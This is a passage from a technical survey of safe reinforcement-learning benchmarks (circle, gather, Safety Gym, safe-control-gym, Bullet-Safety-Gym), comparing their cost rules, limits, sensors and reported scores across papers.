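This newer rule limits a robot's average speed, so no single step is unsafe, whereas the older rule in HalfCheetah-Safe limits how often the robot goes too fast. Under the newer rule, a robot that runs at speed 3 for half an episode and stands still for the other half has the same undiscounted cost as one that runs at 1.5 throughout. Under the older rule, the first robot breaks the speed limit on half of the steps and the second on all of them.

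Zhang, Vuong and Ross set each limit at half the speed that an ordinary PPO agent reached after a million training steps. The limits ranged from 20.14 for the humanoid to 151.99 for the half-cheetah. They depend on how well the PPO agent learned, so repeating the procedure with different PPO code may produce different limits.

The scores also suggest that the reported costs were discounted. With FOCOPS, Zhang, Vuong and Ross's algorithm, the half-cheetah received a reward of 1,612 at a cost of 152. Gym rewards this robot at each step for its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort, and the cost measures speed, so the reward could not exceed an undiscounted cost. With their discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 152 corresponds to an average speed of about 1.5, which over 1,000 steps fits the reward well.

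### The circle task outside rllab

Zhang, Vuong and Ross also rebuilt circle in Gym. They dropped the point-mass because Gym has no such robot, and kept the original geometry for the ant and the humanoid. They set the cost limit at 50, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The speed-limit scores suggest that they discounted the cost by their factor of 0.995, which would let the robot spend about 25% of a full episode outside the strip. Without discounting, it could spend 5% there, about the same share as the ant in 2017.

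All four constrained algorithms ended with an average cost of about 50 in Ant-Circle, but their rewards ranged from 391 for CPO to 966 for FOCOPS. CPO also earned the least reward in Humanoid-Circle. These results were an early sign that CPO would not keep the advantage it had in the 2017 experiments.

In 2023, after the move to Gym, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo still used code from rllab to test ACPO, an algorithm for problems with limits on long-run average cost.

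Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used Ant-Circle to test P3O, which adds a penalty only when the cost is above the limit. Their description of the task contains a small but important difference:

cost = 1 if x > x_lim, and 0 otherwise

The original rule uses |x|, which makes both sides of the circle unsafe, while the printed rule makes only the right side unsafe. This reduces the share of the target circle outside the safe area from 81% to 40%. The ant can follow the circle around the left and has to cut across only on the right, along the line x = 3. At speed 1, this route earns an average reward of 6.9 per step, compared with 3.0 on the long safe loop in the original task.

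The missing bars may be a misprint, since Zhang, Shen and colleagues write that the agent is allowed to move only in a narrow space, which fits the original rule better. Even so, someone who rebuilds the task from the printed formula would get a much easier one.

The settings for circle varied as follows:

| | Point-mass | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | 5 over 50–65 steps | 10 over 500 steps | 10 over 1,000 steps |
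| Chow and colleagues | 7 over 65 steps | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 over 50 steps | 10 over 500 steps | – |
| Zhang, Vuong and Ross | – | 50 over up to 1,000 steps | 50 over up to 1,000 steps |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | – | 50 over 1,000 steps | – |

Scores can differ widely even when the reported settings match. The last two rows give the same limit for the ant, and both groups used a radius of 10, a boundary at 3 and 10 million training steps. Yet FOCOPS earned 966 in the experiments of Zhang, Vuong and Ross and only 232 in those of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who had written their own version of it. A one-sided cost cannot explain the drop, because it would make a high reward easier to earn. The cause may be a difference in the simulated ant or in the code for the algorithm.

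### Why two Point-Gather scores cannot be compared

Point-Gather changed even more than circle:

| | Achiam and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Chow and colleagues | Zhang, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Bombs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reward per apple | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Reward per bomb | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Cost per bomb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps per episode | 15 | 15 | 100 |
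| Cost limit | 0.1 | 2 or 4 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible reward | 20 | 20 | 8 |

A robot that collects two apples and hits one bomb earns 20 under the first set of rules, 10 under the second and 1 under the third. Its cost is 1 under all three, which is ten times the first limit, within the second and twice the third.

Rescaling the rewards does not solve the problem. In experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, P3O earned a reward of 4.57 in Point-Gather at a cost of 0.51. Each bomb reduced the reward by 1, so the robot must have collected about 5.08 apples per episode. At the original 10 points per apple, the reward would be about 51, far above the original maximum of 20.

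The share of apples collected is no better as a common measure. P3O's robot collected 64% of its apples, but it had 100 steps to do so instead of 15.

The penalty for bombs also changes what the task tests. In the original task, only the constraint gives an agent a reason to avoid bombs. When bombs also reduce the reward, even an algorithm that ignores cost learns to avoid them to some extent. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary PPO still exceeded their limit.

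## Safety Gym: navigation tasks built from interchangeable parts

Researchers who used the circle and gather tasks kept changing the limits, rewards and episode lengths. Ray and colleagues saw this as a problem for the whole field, because methods are hard to compare when papers use different environments and evaluation procedures. In November 2019 they released Safety Gym, a fixed set of tasks and the program that builds them. Anyone can use the program to build more tasks.

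Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's three authors, was also first author on "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO). Achiam's thesis presents Safety Gym as the follow-up to the 2017 experiments, which had compared CPO with a competing Lagrangian method only by visual inspection of their learning curves. Safety Gym exposed CPO's limits, and Achiam then worked on improving the Lagrangian method, which led to the damped version by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel.

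### A task as a list of settings

The program is a Python class called Engine, which takes a list of settings from the user, builds the simulated world, computes reward and cost, and handles the usual Gym calls. The file that defines it, *engine.py*, gives a default for every setting, so users only have to specify the ones they want to change.

Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*, a directory page that reprints the project's instructions, includes an example with about ten settings. The example combines the Car robot with the Push task, adds four hazards and four vases, and assigns a cost only to the hazards.

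Each kind of object has three independent settings: how many there are, whether the robot can sense them and whether they carry a cost. Adding a hazard does not turn on the sensor or the cost, so a user can accidentally build a task where the robot cannot sense the hazards, or one where it incurs no cost for driving through them.

The suite comes with three robots:

- Point moves on a flat plane. One control drives it forwards or backwards and another turns it, which makes it the easiest to steer. A small square at the front helps it push boxes.
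- Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back. It has to coordinate both wheels to drive straight or to turn.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each, two at the hip and one at the knee. Ray and colleagues designed it so that even random actions usually keep it upright and move it around a little.

Unlike the ant in gather, Doggo can therefore come across goals and hazards before it has learned to walk.

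Safety Gym has three kinds of task. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere as soon as it arrives. In Button, it has to touch whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it has to move a box into the goal circle. Each success earns a bonus. In the benchmark tasks, the robot also earns a small reward for each bit of progress, such as moving itself or the box closer to the goal. Users can switch this progress reward off in Engine, which makes rewards sparse and the problem much harder.

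### Five things to avoid

Users can mix five kinds of unsafe element in any number:

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A flat circle on the floor with no physical effect | Being inside it |
| Vase | A light block that slides when hit | Touching it or making it move |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed cylinder | Touching it |
| Button | A small fixed sphere | Touching one that is not highlighted |
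| Gremlin | A block that travels in a small circle | Touching it |

The 2017 tasks had nothing like Safety Gym's pillars, which block the robot's way, or its vases, which can be pushed around. Gremlins can run into a stationary robot, so standing still no longer guarantees a cost of zero.

Engine also checks whether a vase is moving, so a vase that the robot has knocked can keep adding to the cost until it stops sliding. When the robot presses the right button, it is still touching that button at the next step, when a different one may be highlighted. For ten steps, Engine therefore suspends the cost of touching wrong buttons, and the robot's button sensor reads zero.

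By default, the cost for each kind of violation is either 0 or 1, and so is the total cost. A robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard gets a cost of 1 for each of the two violations but a total of only 1. Users can switch this rule off, and a hazard's cost then grows as the robot gets closer to its centre.

Engine supplies costs but no cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave the limit to the system designer, so the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode in their experiments is not part of any task. Two papers can therefore use the same Safety Gym task with different cost limits.

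### How the robot senses objects

Unlike the robots in the circle task, Safety Gym's robots do not receive their coordinates. They have basic body sensors, which measure quantities such as acceleration and turning speed, and a simplified form of lidar that Ray and colleagues call pseudo-lidar.

Real lidar sends out beams of light and measures how far they travel before they hit something. Engine can imitate this by tracing rays through the simulated world, but with 16 rays, neighbouring rays are almost 80 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres. A hazard 40 centimetres wide can lie between them undetected. Pseudo-lidar avoids such gaps because Engine computes the readings directly from the positions of all the objects.

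The benchmark tasks divide the full circle around the robot into 16 sectors of 22.5° each and give each kind of object its own set of 16 readings. Suppose a hazard is 1.2 metres away at an angle of 30°, measured from the direction in which the robot is facing. Engine then does the following:

1. It finds the sector. The second sector covers 22.5° to 45°, so the hazard belongs there.
2. It converts the distance into a closeness between 0 and 1. The range is 3 metres, so the reading is (3 − 1.2)/3 = 0.6. An object 3 metres away or more reads 0.
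3. It compares this with any other hazard in the sector and keeps the higher reading. A second hazard 2.4 metres away would read only 0.2, so the nearer one hides it.
4. It gives the neighbouring sectors a share of the signal. The hazard is a third of the way through its sector, so the next sector gets a third of 0.6, or 0.2, and the previous one gets two-thirds, or 0.4.

The last step prevents sudden jumps in the readings. When a hazard drifts from 44.9° to 45.1°, the sectors on either side of 45° both read almost 0.6 before and after the crossing. Without this step, the hazard would vanish from one reading and appear at full strength in the other. The shares also show roughly where in the sector the object is.

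Pseudo-lidar makes sensing easier for the robot in some ways. Each set of readings covers only one kind of object, so a pillar never hides the goal behind it, and the robot never has to tell a vase from a gremlin. According to the *Objects* page of the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the later suite, tasks become significantly harder with ray-traced lidar. Good results with pseudo-lidar are therefore weak evidence that a robot could cope with a real sensor.

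### New layouts for every episode

Engine draws a new layout at the start of every episode by placing the objects one at a time at random points. Each object has a keepout radius, and Engine rejects a point if two keepout circles would overlap. After 100 failed attempts to place an object, it discards the layout and starts again, and after 10,000 failed layouts it stops with an error. Users can fix an object's position or restrict it to certain rectangles.

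Once the layout is complete, Engine checks that the cost is zero, so no episode begins with the robot already incurring a cost. In PointGoal1, the first-level Goal task for the Point robot, the keepout radii ensure that the robot starts at least 58 centimetres from the centre of every hazard, and each hazard has a radius of only 20 centimetres.

Redrawing is meant to prevent the memorisation that the circle task allowed. Ray and colleagues had the same worry about Atari games and the standard MuJoCo robot tasks, which they thought required little or no generalisation. They considered this especially serious for safety, since a robot that is safe only in rooms it has seen before has little use.

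The layouts in training and testing come from the same random process. A good score therefore shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar objects, but it does not show whether the policy can handle unfamiliar objects or a much more crowded floor. Ray and colleagues did not set any layouts aside for testing, although they note that Engine makes this easy to do.

Engine generates each layout from a number called a seed and adds 1 to the seed at every new episode. Runs that start from seeds 0 and 1 therefore go through almost the same sequence of layouts, one episode apart. A training run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes, so test layouts are new only if their seeds lie outside the range of 10,000 seeds used in training.

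### Twenty-seven environments

The benchmark suite combines each of three robots with each of three tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 27 environments. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so only the 18 environments at the other two levels have a constraint.

The nine level 0 environments are for debugging. They help researchers tell whether an agent is struggling with the constraint or with walking, which was hard to do in the 2017 tasks. If Doggo learns to reach goals at level 0 but fails at level 1, walking alone is not the problem.

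The object counts below come from two pages of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, *Goal* for the Goal task and another page for Push. Both pages credit the tasks to Safety Gym.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 hazards, plus 1 vase without a cost | 10 hazards and 10 vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | 2 hazards, plus 1 pillar without a cost | 4 hazards and 4 pillars |

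The environment names follow the same scheme. In `Safexp-DoggoPush2-v0`, for example, Doggo pushes a box at level 2, and `v0` is the version number.

In Goal, the robot has the same sensors at levels 1 and 2, so a policy trained at one level can run at the other without changes to its network. Researchers can therefore test what happens when the safety requirements become stricter after training.

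### One step of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 has eight hazards and one harmless vase in a square 3 metres wide. The hazards cover about 11% of the square. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024) includes a copy of Engine with a newer algorithm, and the code shows what happens at each step. Suppose the robot is 1.20 metres from the centre of the goal and has just driven into a hazard.

1. The policy chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning, and the learning algorithm passes them to `step`.
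2. Engine hands them to MuJoCo, which advances the simulation by ten short physics steps with the same action.
3. Engine measures the distance to the goal again. It is now 1.18 metres, so the reward is 1.20 − 1.18 = 0.02.
4. Engine measures the distance to each hazard. One centre is 0.15 metres away, which is less than the hazard's radius of 0.2, so the cost is 1.
5. Engine checks whether the robot is within 0.3 metres of the goal's centre. It isn't. If it were, the robot would earn a bonus of 1 and Engine would place a new goal.
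6. Engine puts together the new observation and returns it with the reward, a flag that says whether the episode is over, and the info dictionary.

The observation has 60 numbers. Twelve come from the body sensors, and Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists the other 48 as 16 lidar readings each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. The highest hazard reading is now (3 − 0.15)/3 = 0.95. Any reading above 0.933 means the robot is inside a hazard, so the policy directly observes what it is supposed to avoid.

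The info dictionary contains `cost_hazards: 1.0` and `cost: 1.0`. The first entry is the cost for one kind of violation, and the second is the total cost. Other tasks have entries for other kinds of violation. ALF, a reinforcement-learning library that can run Safety Gym's tasks, lists seven kinds, three of them for vases.

Episodes almost always run for the full 1,000 steps, because neither unsafe behavior nor falling over ends them. A policy therefore cannot meet the constraint by falling over immediately, as it could in Ant-Gather.

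### What a detour costs

The reward rule makes PointGoal1 a different kind of problem from circle. The progress rewards on the way to a goal add up to the total reduction in distance, whatever path the robot takes. If the goal is 2 metres away, the robot earns 1.7 for getting within 0.3 metres of its centre and 1 more for arriving. A detour doesn't change this total, but it leaves fewer steps for later goals.

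Avoiding a hazard need not take much time. If a hazard lies exactly halfway between two points 2 metres apart, a robot that moves 2 centimetres per step and drives straight through will take about 20 unsafe steps, most of a limit of 25. The shortest path around the edge of the hazard is 4 centimetres longer, which adds two steps.

Real detours are longer, because hazards can form clusters and the robot cannot turn instantly. Still, a skilled driver should lose little reward by staying safe in PointGoal1, whereas the safe route in the worked example for Ant-Circle lost 70% of the reward. In Ray and colleagues' tests, constrained algorithms nevertheless earned far less reward than unconstrained ones. At least in the simpler tasks, part of that gap probably comes from imperfect steering and learning rather than a conflict built into the task.

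The cost also depends on speed. A robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast spends half as many steps inside it and incurs half the cost. That makes sense if the hazard stands for radiation or heat, but if it stands for a slippery floor or a walkway full of people, the cost encourages the robot to speed up where it should slow down.

### What became of circle and gather

Safety Gym includes Circle as a debug task for checking code, but not as part of the benchmark. In zifanwu's copy of the code, the circle environment no longer has the safe strip that made it a safety task, and it has no cost. The reward also differs, because Engine divides it by the robot's distance from the centre and then by 10. At speed 1 on the target circle, a robot now receives a reward of 0.1 per step, while the ant of 2017 received 10.

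Gather is missing from the benchmark, and Engine has no apples to collect. Its bombs resemble Safety Gym's hazards in some ways, and the circle boundary resembles them in others:

| | Circle boundary | Bomb in gather | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 per step outside | 1 per bomb | 1 per step inside |
| Position | The same in every episode | Random | Random |
| How the robot detects it | Only through its own coordinates | Range sensors | Pseudo-lidar |
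| Effect on movement | None | None | None |

As with bombs, the robot has to notice hazards and steer around them. Like the boundary's cost, a hazard's cost keeps rising until the robot leaves, so the robot can still limit the cost by getting out, which it can't do after hitting a bomb.

Hazards also give an algorithm more examples of unsafe behavior to learn from than rare bombs do. A policy at Ray and colleagues' limit takes 25 unsafe steps per episode, so each batch of data contains hundreds of them.

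### The case for a separate cost

Ray and colleagues also wanted to persuade other researchers to state safety requirements as constraints. They started from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. A limit on cost expresses that requirement directly.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym*, also describes the familiar difficulty of choosing a fixed penalty. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. People can sensibly debate what collision rate is acceptable, but not what fine would produce it.

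Ray and colleagues also argue that beyond some point a system usually doesn't become meaningfully safer, and that a limit marks this point. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also keeps several scores separate, has no standard way to mark it. The argument is convincing for something like the temperature of a motor, but less so for collisions with people, where five a year is clearly better than ten even if the limit is ten.

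They also reject two other definitions of safety. Some researchers call an agent safe if it can undo everything it does, but this rules out good irreversible actions, such as cutting a plank to size, along with bad ones. Others look only at the reward, for example by requiring that it never fall below some minimum. Ray and colleagues object that this mixes up how well an agent does its job with how safely it behaves.

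The main objection to Safety Gym's use of constraints comes from work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Reward functions often fail because the designer forgot something or accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour. A cost function is also written by hand and can fail in the same ways, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function.

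In Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task, hitting the vase adds no cost, so a robot can do it repeatedly and still have a perfect safety record. This is deliberate, but the scores would be the same if the designer had forgotten to turn the cost on.

Ray and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that constraints are compatible with methods that learn what people want from human judgements, since a method that can learn a reward function can also learn a cost function. They do not claim that constraints solve the problem. They also conjecture that splitting instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes them easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against hitting people still applies when the product being assembled changes, even though the reward function for the old product is of little use for the new one.

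The first part of the reply is sound, but it leaves the hard part to the learning methods. The second part is plausible for general rules such as not hitting people, but many rules depend on the task. In Button, touching a particular button is a success at one moment and a violation at the next, so a prohibition learned without regard to the current goal would often be wrong.

Because Safety Gym's parts are interchangeable, researchers could learn a cost function for hazards from human judgements in Goal, then test directly whether it still works in Push. Ray and colleagues recommend combining constraints with learned specifications in future work, but all the costs in their experiments are hand-written.

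## safe-control-gym: constraints for control theory and learning together

Control engineers usually use a robot's equations of motion to work out which commands are safe. Safety Gym does not supply those equations, so it mainly suits methods that learn by trial and error. In September 2021, Yuan, Hall and colleagues at the University of Toronto published *safe-control-gym*, a suite for both kinds of method. It keeps OpenAI's Gym interface and adds the information a control engineer would expect.

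The suite grew out of a literature review. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) compared safe-learning methods from control theory and reinforcement learning and found that researchers tested them in very different ways. Papers on learning a robot's dynamics often used abstract numerical examples, while papers on safe reinforcement learning mostly used simulations. In both groups, only a minority of papers came with code. The review presented a first version of the suite as a common testing ground.

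### The systems and the tasks

The suite uses the PyBullet physics engine to simulate a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The cart-pole, a standard test problem since the 1980s, is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors that moves only up and down in the one-dimensional version and within a vertical plane in the two-dimensional one. Later versions of the suite also include a drone that flies freely in three dimensions.

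| System | Numbers in the state | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4: position and speed of the cart, angle and turning speed of the pole | Force on the cart |
| 1D quadrotor | 2: height and vertical speed | Total thrust |
| 2D quadrotor | 6: position, velocity, tilt and turning speed | Thrust of two pairs of rotors |
| 3D quadrotor (later) | 12: position, velocity, three angles and their rates | Thrust of each rotor |

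The one-dimensional drone's upward acceleration is T/m − g, where T is the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. All the original systems are unstable. A drone that switches off its rotors falls, whereas a robot in the circle task can avoid all cost by standing still.

Each system comes with two tasks. In stabilisation, the controller has to bring the system to a fixed state and hold it there, for example with the pole upright. In trajectory tracking, it has to follow a moving target along a circle, a sine wave, a figure-eight or a square. Both tasks can use the same measure of performance:

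J = ½ Σ [(x − x_ref)ᵀ Q (x − x_ref) + (u − u_ref)ᵀ R (u − u_ref)]

Here x is the state, u is the action, and x_ref and u_ref are their target values. The matrices Q and R weight the errors and the effort. Control theorists call J a cost, but it measures poor task performance, not unsafe behaviour. A learning agent can use −J as its reward.

### Three additions to Gym

The first addition is a symbolic model, a set of equations that a program can evaluate, differentiate and put into an optimisation problem. Yuan and colleagues wrote these models in CasADi, a free library. At the start of each episode, the environment returns a dictionary containing the equations of motion, the performance measure and the constraints. A controller can read this dictionary, but an ordinary learning agent doesn't have to.

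The second addition is a set of explicit constraints on the state, the action or both. The user writes each one as a function c that must not be positive:

c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step

The environment evaluates c at each step and puts the result in the `info` dictionary, as Safety Gym does with its costs. Unlike Safety Gym's default cost, which is 0 or 1, the value of c also gives the size of a violation or of the remaining margin.

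The third addition is a set of reproducible disturbances. Users can add noise, a sudden lasting shift or a brief jolt to the actions or measurements. They can also randomize the drone's mass or the pole's length for each episode, or push the robot with outside forces. A short configuration file records these choices, so another group can run the same experiment without reconstructing it from a paper, as researchers had to do with circle and gather.

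### One constraint and two ways to use it

The paper's example configuration keeps the cart within 1 metre of the centre and its speed within 0.2 metres per second. It also limits the pole's angle to 0.3 radians, or about 17°, and its turning speed to 0.05 radians per second. The limit on the right-hand side of the track is

c(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0

where x now stands for the cart's position. Take a cart at x = 0.99 that is moving right at 0.2 metres per second. With 50 decisions per second, it travels 4 millimetres per step. If nothing changes, c will be −0.006 after one step, −0.002 after two and +0.002 after three.

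In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses the equations of motion to predict this. At every step it solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence of forces over a set number of future steps that gives the lowest J while keeping c at or below 0 throughout. It applies the first force in the sequence, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

A push to the left slows the cart but tips the pole to the right, and the cart then has to move right, towards the limit, to get back under the pole. The controller therefore has to plan more than three steps ahead, far enough to include this manoeuvre, and begin it well before x reaches 0.99.

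A learning agent without a model gets no such warning. It receives a positive c only after the third step, when the cart has already crossed the limit. The algorithm can turn this value into a cost of 1 and train with CPO or a Lagrangian method, or subtract a penalty from the reward. Brunke and colleagues ended the episode at any violation in their cart-pole experiment. In each case the agent must cross the limit, usually many times, before its policy changes.

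The same configuration file disturbs the measurements with noise whose standard deviation, 0.05, equals the limit on the pole's turning speed. If the noise is Gaussian, a motionless pole will appear to break that limit about a third of the time.

### Every step or on average

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest level, a constraint holds at every step. At the middle level, it holds with at least a chosen probability. At the lowest level, the method only encourages the robot to respect it. They place limits on expected total cost, along with CPO, at the lowest level.

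The guarantee provided by a limit on average cost depends on the size of the limit. If every unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost, any episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the limit d. A policy that meets Point-Gather's limit of 0.1 therefore avoids violations in at least 90% of episodes. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a policy could meet it with 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

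In theory, limiting the average cost to 0 is the same as forbidding violations, because costs are never negative and can average 0 only if violations have probability 0. *SB-TRPO* (2025) relies on this to aim for near-certain safety in Safety-Gymnasium, and sets the limit to 0 for every algorithm it compares. But a limit of 0 changes only the goal of training. The algorithm still learns where the danger is from violations, and still estimates its policy's safety from a finite number of episodes.

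Constraints at every step can become impossible to satisfy. If a drone is flying fast towards a wall, there may be no command that stops it in time, and the optimisation problem then has no solution. Engineers often soften the constraint by allowing violations but penalising them heavily in J. An average limit avoids this difficulty and suits harms that build up gradually, such as wear or exposure to heat. For a collision that destroys the robot, a constraint at every step is closer to what a designer wants.

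### Control and learning on the same axes

Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare three families of methods:

- The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) represents traditional control. It replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation and calculates the best response to any error.
- GP-MPC represents learning-based control. It is a predictive controller with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from data how far the real motion departs from the predicted motion. Where the Gaussian process is unsure, the controller keeps further away from the constraints.
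- PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) represent reinforcement learning and have no model.

The researchers gave GP-MPC wrong values for quantities such as mass so that it would have something to learn. They describe these values as "overestimated by 150%", but in the review's drone experiment they were 150% of the true values, or 50% too high.

All the methods balanced the pole and followed a 1-metre-radius circle in the two-dimensional drone task. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC moved the cart almost exactly as an LQR with the correct values did, so it had learned to make up for its faulty model. On the circle, LQR had fairly large errors because its linear approximation fits a tilting drone poorly. PPO and SAC oscillated slowly about the path. Yuan and colleagues show the errors in graphs, without a table of values.

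The differences in data were much larger. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match untrained GP-MPC, and GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. In the review's experiments, GP-MPC learned to stabilise the drone from 800 samples, or 80 seconds of flight, while each reinforcement learning method trained on more than nine hours of cart-pole data. The tasks differed, so this difference of about 400-fold is only a rough guide.

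Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the model that GP-MPC starts with. The comparison therefore measures how much an agent is held back by not knowing the equations, and is weaker evidence about which method learns better. This disadvantage is avoidable for a drone, since its equations fit on a few lines. Good equations are much harder to write down for a robot that pushes boxes or handles cloth, so the result may not apply there.

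The constraint results follow a similar pattern. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC needed far fewer examples to reduce its violations than PPO with a safety layer, an added network that learns to correct unsafe actions. After training, the two violated the constraints for a similar share of the time. Plain PPO also violated the constraints less often as it trained, although its training did not account for them, probably because a well-balanced pole near the centre seldom breaks a limit.

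In a second test, the drone's assigned path ran outside its permitted area, so it could not follow the path and obey the constraint at once. The circle task creates the same conflict. GP-MPC stayed within the constraint, though its tracking error grew, while PPO with the safety layer had trouble balancing tracking with constraint satisfaction.

In tests with changed pole lengths, LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than the reinforcement learning methods. Training PPO on random pole lengths made it more robust. An agent trained against an adversary that disturbed its actions coped well with noisy actions but less well with changed pole lengths.

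### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and the robot. It lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² such that the next state stays in the safe set

The safe set contains only the states from which the robot can keep satisfying the constraints, so it is smaller than the set of states that satisfy them now. The cart at x = 0.99 breaks no constraint yet, but if it can no longer stop in time, it is already outside the safe set. A filter of this kind needs equations of motion and explicit constraints, and safe-control-gym supplies both. When Brunke and colleagues added one to a poorly trained PPO agent that had broken the cart-pole's constraints, the agent stayed within them, and the filter intervened mostly near the boundary.

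Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the effect of also using the filter during training. Their drone, which moved in three dimensions, had five seconds to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than the permitted area. The filtered agent lost reward for each correction and began every episode in a state the filter had found safe.

| | PPO trained without filter | PPO trained with filter |
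|---|---|---|
| Training steps in violation | 82.8% | 0.22% |
| Score with filter on (maximum 250) | 200.2 | 214.1 |
| Score with filter off | 222.1 | 31.2 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 11.6 ms |

In the final tests, neither agent violated a constraint with the filter on, but both did with it off. Without the filter, the agent trained with it could barely fly because it had learned to rely on the corrections. A correction penalty ten times as large restored that agent's score without the filter to 210.7, but it still violated constraints.

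Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO and report that it did not converge on their tasks. They suggest that the tasks had too many dimensions and made safety too hard to ensure. The first reason is doubtful, since CPO had already trained an ant whose state has 32 numbers, and this drone's state has only 12. The tight constraints are a more likely cause, but the failure is weak evidence about CPO without details of the settings.

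Filters have two weaknesses. First, they can make the robot jerk back and forth at the boundary as the controller repeatedly steers toward it and the filter corrects the motion. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduced this jerking by more than a factor of four on a real drone by planning corrections over several steps. Second, a filter's guarantee holds only while the model's error stays below an assumed bound. In the 2024 flights with a real drone, the researchers measured errors of up to 0.1267 but set the bound at 0.0515 because they treated the largest errors as outliers.

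### What the suite leaves out

The standard tasks in safe-control-gym have no obstacles, randomly placed goals or lidar. The controller receives the robot's state directly, with optional noise, so it never has to recognise a hazard. safe-control-gym tests controllers on random masses and starting positions, while Safety Gym tests policies on random layouts, so a good result in one suite is little evidence of a good result in the other.

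A 2022 competition extended the suite with gates and obstacles. In *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe how teams used this version to fly a small drone through the gates. At the harder levels, the gates and obstacles moved, and the program received a gate's exact position only when the drone was less than half a metre away. A flight succeeded only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations.

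Adding obstacles did not by itself make the suite a demanding test of learning. The three best teams in the competition planned their routes with conventional methods, and the winners mentioned reinforcement learning only as something to explore later. Participants rated the competition's relevance at 4.5 out of 5 for robotics but only 3.1 for learning. Some said the scenarios varied too little to require learning and that the scoring penalized time spent on it.

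safe-control-gym appeals most to researchers who need the robot's equations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers methods that prove safety from a model of the robot, rates it the most suitable benchmark for those methods.

### Releases and upkeep

The Toronto group kept separate releases of the code for the review and the 2021 paper, so other researchers can still rerun either set of experiments. RepositoryStats dates version 1.0.0 to 21 October 2024, and Ecosyste.ms records code changes up to 1 May 2025. The suite never depended on mujoco-py, and its developers have moved it from Gym to Gymnasium. But the dependency list in Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* limits it to the 0.28 series of Gymnasium, so it cannot share an installation with software that needs a newer version.

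In June 2026 the group, now called the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab, still offered the suite to participants in a conference tutorial, the *L4DC’26 Tutorial on Bridging Control and Learning for Safe and Scalable Autonomy*. The tutorial describes the suite, with its original three systems and two tasks, alongside a newer drone simulator called Crazyflow.

Speed is one reason for the newer program. With constraints and disturbances switched on, safe-control-gym's two-dimensional drone runs 7.6 times faster than real time, or about 380 decisions per second, so a single copy would take over seven hours to make 10 million decisions. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) report a peak of about 900 million simulation steps per second on one consumer graphics card, with many drones running in parallel. They also supply the equations of motion in CasADi, so predictive controllers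 can use the new simulator too.

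## Bullet-Safety-Gym: the earlier tasks on a free physics engine

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) rebuilt circle, gather and two other tasks in one Python package, so that researchers could run them all with the same robots and interface. It used PyBullet, the free physics engine also used in safe-control-gym.

Gronauer, at the Technical University of Munich, had two reasons for the project. Most researchers were testing safe algorithms on their own environments, which made results hard to compare. Most benchmark software also depended on MuJoCo, which was proprietary when Gronauer created the repository in March 2021. The dependence on MuJoCo was the original reason, but it mattered much less by the time the report came out in January 2022, because DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code that year. Gronauer notes in a footnote that circumstances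 had "luckily changed". The first reason still applied, because a common code base is useful on any engine.

### Four robots and four tasks

The suite has four robots:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | What the action sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 7 | 2 | A force along the floor |
| Car | 7 | 2 | Wheel speed and steering angle |
| Drone | 17 | 4 | Speed of each rotor |
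| Ant | 33 | 8 | Torque at each leg joint |

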